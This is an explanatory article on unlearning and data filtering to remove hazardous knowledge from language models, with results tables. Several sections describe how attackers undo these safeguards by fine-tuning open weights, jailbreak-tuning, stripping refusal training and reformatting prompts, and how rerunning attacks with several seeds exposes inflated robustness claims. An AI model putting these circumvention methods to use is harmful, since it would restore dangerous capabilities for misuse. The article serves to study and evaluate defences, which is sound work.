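Filtering the training data can't help a developer who has already trained the model, unless they retrain it from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* explores a way to rebuild a model with less compute. It first tests whether perfect unlearned behaviour is enough to resist relearning.

In one experiment, researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Measured by outputs alone, this was nearly perfect unlearning. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model that had also been trained to copy the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The models' outputs were nearly the same,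 so the bilingual model's leftover ability must have come from its old weights.

Training a new model to copy another model's predictions is called distillation. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), applies it to a copy with damaged weights, which takes less training than starting with random ones. It has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model. The result, which may only suppress the knowledge, becomes the teacher.
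2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's predictions on unlabelled pretraining text until it has recovered the wanted abilities.

The damage in the second step follows

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the teacher's weights, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new model, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the copy keeps its old weights, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a completely new model. Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more robust removal but required more training to repair the copy.

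The unlabelled text in the third step can still contain the unwanted material because the copy learns from the teacher's predictions, not from the actual next words. The paper's main unlearning method makes those predictions as uninformative as possible on unwanted text. The developer therefore only has to label the small samples used for unlearning, which came to about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

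The main tests used models with 100 million parameters. In one test, the researchers removed Korean and kept English. In another, they removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction. They attacked each model for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and reported the attacker's best result. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute.

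For a frontier model, 60% of pretraining is still very expensive. But many developers already distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them the extra cost is mostly the unlearning step. The outcome depends on how well that step works. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% after the best method, and distilling it gave weaker results.

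The evidence is thinner for hazardous knowledge. The researchers applied a light version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP with seven different attacks. It slowed relearning in every setting, but general knowledge on MMLU fell by 4.88%, and other robust methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. They may be right, but the result with 60% to 80% of the compute comes from much smaller models, and about half of the language data for those models was unwanted, whereas a real hazardous subject would be a tiny part of the dataset.

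### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Knowledge localisation lets the model learn the unwanted material but controls which weights store it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the basic technique, gradient routing, in 2024. It restricts which weights each training example can change, so that the developer can later delete the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. The model uses all its weights to process documents labelled as unwanted, but training on them changes only the reserved weights. For clearly harmless documents, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model is trained to work without them. Documents with uncertain labels train the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved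 weights to zero.

Researchers tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, aiming to remove its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained other models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

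| Removal method | Fine-tuning steps to full recovery | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models provide the control that most relearning studies lack, so this experiment comes close to measuring robust unlearning. Biology made up about 137 million of the original 3.7 billion training tokens, or 3.7%. Restoring the SGTM model's biology knowledge took about two thirds of that amount, while a tenth was enough after RMU.

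SGTM made the model slightly worse on general topics, equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the training compute, but it preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, even though it removed more biology. Some of its robustness may be due to the model being weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of similar general ability, the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages.

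SGTM's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from fewer than one million. Once the reserved weights have specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes them too. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption. Data filtering lacks this protection, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

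### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended localisation to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every layer of the model. The output of that part of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

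where $E_1$ is the core that handles general knowledge, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Leaving a module off after training removes its subject.

The routing rule depends on the type of text. On general text, the core runs and learns, and occasionally a random module runs too so that the core learns to work with it. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core and other shared weights learn from it only with a set probability. Anthropic's general-audience introduction to the method, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the shared weights as temporarily frozen. In the main experiment with realistic data, the probability was 0.5, so they were frozen about half the time.

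Roland and colleagues score each version by its compute ratio:

$$\text{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M, D_i))}{L_i^{-1}(\ell(M_{\text{BL}}, D_i))}$$

Here $\ell(M, D_i)$ is model $M$'s prediction loss on dataset $D_i$, and $M_{\text{BL}}$ is a baseline model trained on all the data. $L_i$ gives the baseline's loss at each training step, so $L_i^{-1}$ converts a loss into the number of steps the baseline took to reach it. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts the text as well as the baseline did halfway through training. Even a perfectly filtered model will score above zero on virology papers, because predicting them depends largely on knowing ordinary English.

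The GRAM experiments used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a GRAM module removed its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. The recovery test consisted of fine-tuning each model on 512 passages from the removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens, and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, a method applied after training.

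This attack is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used about 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues say the weaker attack models a limited adversary, and they expect a larger one to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind the baseline on virology, and the attack recovered less. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. But the attack always used 0.5 million tokens while the training data grew with the models, and the attacker's shrinking share of the data probably explains some of the improvement. The results for the two largest sizes come from single training runs. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the subject it was supposed to keep departed from the trend,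 which they attribute to their training settings.

When only half of the training data was labelled, GRAM did better than filtering. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, where lower is better. The filter treated unlabelled virology as general text, whereas GRAM trained on it with every module on, and the virology module seems to have absorbed much of it. This could matter a great deal in practice, since nobody has perfect labels for trillions of tokens. Still, a ratio of 0.60 means the model predicted the removed subjects as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training.

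How much compute GRAM saves depends on how many versions the developer wants. For the five versions in the experiment, filtering took five training runs and GRAM took one. A developer who wants a single version with everything removed saves no compute. GRAM also increases active parameters by up to 10% in the part of each layer that holds the modules. Training LoRA adapters on top of a filtered model worked nearly as well as GRAM, but the adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once and, like filtering, they had trouble with missing labels.

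Anthropic says that it does not use GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The scores above all measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether switching off a module makes a model fail at practical tasks in that module's subject, or how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Hazardous knowledge that overlaps with useful knowledge

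All of these methods require someone to decide what counts as the unwanted subject, and the dangerous parts of biology overlap with the useful parts. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, filtering too aggressively mainly made models worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Shilov and colleagues found that dropping only biology articles made a model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even though its training data included all the articles on those subjects.

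Better classifiers would help a filter tell harmless documents from harmful ones, but they can't help when the same fact is useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, and says this applies to filtering as much as to GRAM.

Overlap can also leave more knowledge in the model than the developer intended. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French although its developers trained it on English documents, apparently from a few French phrases quoted in the text.

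Removing knowledge also leaves some problems unaddressed. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that this is because a model needs precise facts to help with a biological weapon but not to be abusive. If so, filtering works well for removing specialised knowledge but poorly for changing how a model tends to behave.

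### Facts from prompts, searches and reasoning

A model can use facts it never learned if somebody puts them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models an abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did badly on biology without help but did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book material.

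Search tools can supply facts in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this may not help an attacker much, because someone who can find the information through a model's search tool could find it without the model. This argument is reasonable for isolated facts, but it is weaker if the attacker can find the papers and needs help understanding them, because a filtered model with good general reasoning may still be able to explain what it reads. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

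Removing facts might not limit a stronger model if it can work them out from the science it retains. This question came up when Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented GRAM on the forum LessWrong. The reply there was that removal would still be useful, because reconstructing virology from material in the prompt takes far more compute than using knowledge learned in training, and the provider of a closed model can monitor prompts. The provider loses that oversight once outsiders run the model themselves, and the extra compute matters less as compute gets cheaper. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues measured whether a strong model could rederive what they removed.

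### Results from small models

The models in these relearning tests had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and even the largest were weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and did not train it to follow instructions. It is hard to know how well their results apply to a frontier model.

Some evidence suggests that removal works better at larger scale. Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased. But Shilov and colleagues cite data poisoning research in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous knowledge behaves similarly, a filter with a fixed error rate becomes less effective as the dataset grows, because it lets more documents through in total. Localisation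 may cope better. When Shilov and colleagues increased model size from 8 to 64 million parameters, a smaller share of unlabelled knowledge leaked into the rest of the model, though these models are all tiny.

Frontier developers may have better evidence than they have published. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they measured success. No public relearning test appears to compare filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model, probably in part because this would require a second pretraining run.

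## Unlearning when the weights are open

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up every protection that runs outside them. Users can disable the filters, and Casper and colleagues explain that the developer can no longer monitor use, check who the users are or enforce a usage policy. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, where anyone can try to undo it.

### What is left after release

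Publishing weights is also irreversible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that open models carry different risks from closed ones, partly because once they are released, determined attackers could fine-tune them and OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over three million a month on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Taking the model off the site would make it harder to find, but existing copies would keep working, even if the developer later found that unlearning had missed part of a subject.

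Two kinds of safeguard still apply after someone downloads a model: refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, and removal of the knowledge needed to fulfill them. Users routinely remove refusal training. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Open models also pass between many people, often in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible when a modified version does harm.

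Sharing also means that a relearning attack only has to succeed once, because whoever carries it out can upload the restored model for everyone else to download. Unlearning therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, even if most people who would misuse the model could never fine-tune it themselves. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious.

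### Attackers with unlimited attempts

Open weights also make unlearning harder to test. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between average-case safety, or whether a typical user will remove a safeguard by accident, and worst-case security, or whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. The paper compares evaluating worst-case security to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise rate an unlearned model by naming the attacks it withstands, but an attacker who has the weights can use other attacks.

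The attacker can also keep trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of working at least once in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. A developer who runs such an attack once will probably see it fail and may conclude that the safeguard holds.

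Qi and colleagues found this problem in the published tests of two defences, RepNoise and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). RepNoise pushes the model's activations for harmful requests towards random noise. TAR first scrambles the activations for hazardous text, much as RMU does, and then trains the model to withstand fine-tuning. Its developers had tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

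Qi and colleagues reran three of those attacks on a TAR model, using the developers' own code and five random seeds for each attack. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, no better than chance. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. For each attack, the highest-scoring of the five runs passed 60%, close to the score of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct model before unlearning. The developers' figures were within the range of the new runs, so they had mistaken a lucky result for a typical one.

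RepNoise failed in the same way. At two of the three learning rates tested, the most successful of five attacks left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library, the attacks on both defences became more reliable.

Part of TAR's resistance seems to come from making the start of fine-tuning unstable. The first few steps produced very large updates, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these broke the model before it could relearn anything. An attack that kept training stable recovered most of the accuracy every time. Such a defence protects less than removing the knowledge would, because the attacker only has to train more carefully.

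### Recovery by accident, and recovery without training

Qi and colleagues used no harmful data in some of their attacks. They fine-tuned the TAR model on its own retain set of harmless biology text, and this also restored most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. The retain set should not contain the knowledge TAR was meant to remove, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights. With RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful requests.

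These results agree with Hu and colleagues' work on benign relearning. With open weights, only the user can check whether their fine-tuning has accidentally restored the knowledge, and an honest user may not think to do so.

Qi and colleagues recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge from an early version of the TAR model without fine-tuning it. They put the WMDP questions in the model's ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answers, instead of comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45%. The second version of TAR fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

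How developers summarise their tests can also make a defence look better than it is. TAR's developers reported the mean result over all 28 attacks, but 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, which both teams found largely broke the defence. An attacker needs only one attack that works, but the average gives those two little weight.

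Qi and colleagues tested only two methods and acknowledge that such defences may still make attacks harder. But they mostly used attacks that the developers said their defences could resist, so a less restricted attacker would probably do better. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across the field. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best defences that outside researchers have tested lasted only several hundred steps.

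### TamperBench

A shared test makes such differences easier to see. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a defence added by other researchers. Two of the attacks fine-tune a model on harmless data, to imitate an accident. Six train it on harmful data in different ways, and the ninth disturbs its activations while it runs.

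For each attack on each model, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that did not damage the model too much. The worst-case score for a model $M$ is

$$\max_{a,\,c}\; S(M_{a,c}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(M_{a,c}) \ge 0.9\,U(M)$$

where $M_{a,c}$ is the model after attack $a$ with settings $c$. $S$ is a grade from 0 to 1 on a test called StrongREJECT, which measures whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. $U$ is its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The second condition excludes attacks that leave a model willing to answer but too damaged to be useful. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of one eight-billion-parameter model had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

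Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, so an attacker gains little by adding the jailbreak prompts.

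Two defences, CRL and TAR, did better than the rest, but each was only partly effective. CRL, which builds on circuit breaking, reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious attacks the average was 0.85 with or without it. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

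Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but did not lower it for the other two. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 10%, but those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness after the attacks.

The defences were more useful against a weak attack that used few training steps and mostly harmless data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning, Booster and a version of TAR both left scores of at least 0.82, even with the best settings. These defences might therefore help with careless users, but a deliberate attacker will not choose the weak attack.

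Larger models don't seem to resist harmful fine-tuning any better. In a smaller set of experiments, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93 and the eight-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues studied whether models refuse harmful requests, so the results don't directly measure unlearning. They left defences based on ignorance, such as filtered training data, for later work. A fluent model could also get a high grade with a convincing but wrong answer. The results do show that refusal training is a poor backup for unlearning, because a user can probably extract any hazardous knowledge that survives in open weights.

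### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has machine learning expertise, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

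They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate on them to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and on that one it was one point ahead. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

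Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed many of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix.

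OpenAI used these results in two ways when deciding whether to release the model. Its safety policy has a threshold called "High", which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b also stayed below High in both subjects. OpenAI then decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

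Outside experts also reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of the model. Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

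### Why the filter seemed to fail

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues checked whether this had worked by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but after they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

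In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered models stayed near chance on hazardous biology questions and relearned the subject slowly. The most obvious difference is the amount removed. O'Brien and colleagues left out every document their filter flagged, whereas halving a dataset leaves half of it. In a training set of trillions of tokens, that half could be enough for a model to learn most of the same facts, because important facts usually appear in more than one document.

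Casper and colleagues suggest that the results of filtering depend on the details of how developers do it. In the studies they reviewed, filters that covered a whole scientific field produced durable safeguards, while filters for niche topics did not. They add that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

The use of different tests may also explain part of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of facts with multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concentrated on harder tasks, such as working out why an experiment went wrong, where strong reasoning could make up for missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when given the relevant text.

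OpenAI's comparison is also much less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on filtered and unfiltered data, but o4-mini may differ from gpt-oss in many ways besides its biology data. Without the filter, gpt-oss might have been better at biology. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss remained capable in biology despite this filter, but weak evidence about filtering in general.

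Wallace and colleagues suggest that if cutting the biology data made little difference, an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more biology text may not gain much either. The likely reason is that the model already knows most of what the text could teach it, so a small gain would not be very reassuring. They did not test whether such training helps, and they say restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable.

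### When another open model has the knowledge

Even perfect removal protects little if an attacker can download a different model that still has the knowledge. This objection played a part in the gpt-oss release. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but during testing the open-weight models Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 also came out. They were good enough at biology that OpenAI no longer expected gpt-oss to add much. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the rival models adversarially, so an attacker could probably have made them more capable than their scores indicate.

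The objection is strong when a developer's model trails other open models. Hazardous knowledge becomes openly available when the first capable open model containing it is released. Removing the knowledge from one model delays this only if that model would have been the first, and only until another capable open model with the knowledge is released.

The case for robust unlearning is weaker when only closed models have the targeted knowledge, because their providers can still filter requests and watch for misuse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about seven points.

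The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch AI's estimate to nearly eight months. The same analysis warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may use outside hosts that serve degraded versions of open models. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a visual test about assembling furniture.

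These figures give a rough idea of how quickly open models might reach a dangerous level, though none of them measures hazardous knowledge directly. In July 2025, OpenAI was treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If biology followed general capability, a four-month lag would have brought open models to the same level by November 2025. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of six to 12 months, which would have brought them there by July 2026 at the latest. The developer of a leading open model today therefore can't count on finding, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that the model would stay below High even after an attacker had fine-tuned it.

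For such a developer, removal could delay open access to the knowledge, perhaps by a few months, during which it would be available only through services that can monitor its use. The length of the delay depends on how close rival developers are. OpenAI's rivals had caught up with gpt-oss in biology before it was released. The delay also depends on how well the removal works. If a few hundred training examples can reverse it, the delay ends as soon as somebody uploads a restored copy.

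A model can lead in one hazardous subject without leading overall. OpenAI found that no single open model was consistently the best at biology. An attacker's hardware also limits which models they can run. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, and a model of that size could be the most capable one that many people can run privately. Its developer might therefore have good reason to remove hazardous knowledge, even if much larger and better open models still have it.

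The objection also becomes self-fulfilling if every developer relies on it. Each can leave the knowledge in because a rival's model already contains it, which gives the next developer the same reason to do so. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could carry open models to a High or critical level even if no single release made a clear difference. They therefore recommend that developers assess a model's absolute danger as well as how much it adds to what people can already download.

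## Unlearning when the weights are closed but customers can fine-tune

Customers of a fine-tuning API can change a model's weights, so relearning attacks can work in this release mode too. But the provider keeps the fine-tuned model and can apply unlearning again before anyone uses it.

### A fine-tuning job from upload to use

Suppose a company that sells equipment to vaccine laboratories wants a model to answer its customers' technical questions. It has several thousand old support conversations and wants the model to learn from the best answers.

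The company first needs an account with access to fine-tuning. Providers can ask for more proof of identity for some kinds of training than for others. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model to verified organisations. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grading program scores the model's answers. Any paying customer could fine-tune the smaller GPT-4.1 nano on example answers.

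The company then uploads its conversations, and the provider can screen them for material that breaks its rules. Published work, including experiments by Yoon and colleagues, has found that screening alone is not enough.

The provider decides which models customers can fine-tune, by which methods and with which settings. If a model relearns removed knowledge, it does so during fine-tuning.

The provider can test the tuned model before releasing it. OpenAI's fine-tuning jobs include an automated moderation test, part of which appears to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A provider that relies on unlearning would also need to test for the removed subjects, because refusals are weak evidence of what a model knows. If the model passes, the provider hosts it for the customer and can monitor the prompts and answers.

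| Step | Could removed knowledge return here? | What the provider can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Customer check | No | Turn the customer away |
| Data screening | No | Reject the file |
| Training | Yes | Stop the job or discard the result |
| Testing | No, but a test may reveal that it has returned | Apply unlearning and test again, or withhold the model |
| Hosting | No | Apply unlearning to the hosted model, or take it offline |
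| Monitoring | No | Block answers or suspend the customer |

The last three rows have no equivalent for open weights.

### Unlearning after the customer's training

Li and colleagues had this situation in mind when they excluded relearning from their threat model. An adversary can fine-tune a closed model through the API, even on harmful data, but the provider applies unlearning afterwards and so makes the final change to the weights.

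Post-hoc unlearning has an advantage over pretraining data filtering here because the provider can apply it after a customer fine-tunes the model. Filtering happens before fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues point out that users may put hazardous knowledge back into a filtered model by fine-tuning it. Unlearning after fine-tuning can also target the knowledge the customer added, provided that the forget set covers the subject.

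When customers can fine-tune a model through an API, a relearning experiment needs to measure the model's score after the attacker has retrained it and the provider has applied unlearning again. Most experiments end before that second round of unlearning, once retraining has brought the score back up. Li and colleagues did not measure the score after the second round.

Running a complete unlearning procedure on every tuned model could be expensive for a provider with many customers, and some methods would be impractical. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) tests one method, RELOAD, on image classifiers, using gradients that the developer stores during training. If somebody fine-tunes the classifier, the developer has to recompute those gradients over the original and new data together. That is manageable for a small collection of images, but for a large language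 model it could mean reprocessing trillions of tokens for each customer.

### How K-FADE makes a reusable update

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) tests an approach that takes less compute. The provider unlearns the original model once, stores the resulting weight change, and adds it to each fine-tuned model. The paper's unlearning method, K-FADE, is designed to find the change that suppresses the forget set most for a given amount of disturbance to the retain set.

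Let $\delta$ be the change in the weights and $g$ the gradient of the forget loss, arranged so that moving along $g$ makes the forget-set text less probable. The method measures disturbance as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's predictions on the retain set before and after the change. With no change the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change:

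$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

The matrix $G$, called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, records how sensitive the predictions on the retain set are to changes in the weights. Maximising $g^\top \delta$ while holding $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ at a fixed budget $\epsilon^2$ gives

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{G^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}}$$

Here $G^{-1}$ protects the retain set, as a retain loss does in other methods. Suppose changing either of two weights would suppress the forget set equally well, but the retain set is a hundred times as sensitive to the first, as measured by $G$. If the two weights don't interact, K-FADE changes the first by a hundredth as much as the second.

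The full matrix $G$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too big to store for a language model. K-FADE handles each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of $G$ with much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to a few million.

McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr-7B, the same small model that Li and colleagues had used. They took four steps on WMDP's biology documents and four on its cybersecurity documents, and recalculated $G$ before each step. The whole run needed a single high-end chip. To transfer the result to a fine-tuned model, they set

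$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's weights. The part in brackets is the stored update. Adding it takes one addition per weight and no further training.

The same sum can be written as $\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + (\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$, which adds the customer's changes to the unlearned model. In principle, a provider could therefore train each customer's model from the original weights, where there is no unlearning to undo, and add the unlearning update at the end. But the tuned model would have all the hazardous knowledge until then, so forgetting that step even once would leave a customer with an unprotected model.

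The formula doesn't guarantee that the two changes will work well together. McKinney and colleagues computed the update for the original model, so it may have less effect, or do more damage, after a customer's training has changed the weights.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

Before any fine-tuning, K-FADE suppressed the hazardous subjects about as well as RMU and ELM, a method that steers the model towards harmless answers, but changed the model's ordinary answers less than either. The last column of the table gives this change as the average KL divergence from the original model on answers to 30,000 general instructions, multiplied by 100.

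| Zephyr-7B | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU (general knowledge) | Conversation, out of 10 | Change in ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 6.7 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 5.3 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 2.9 |

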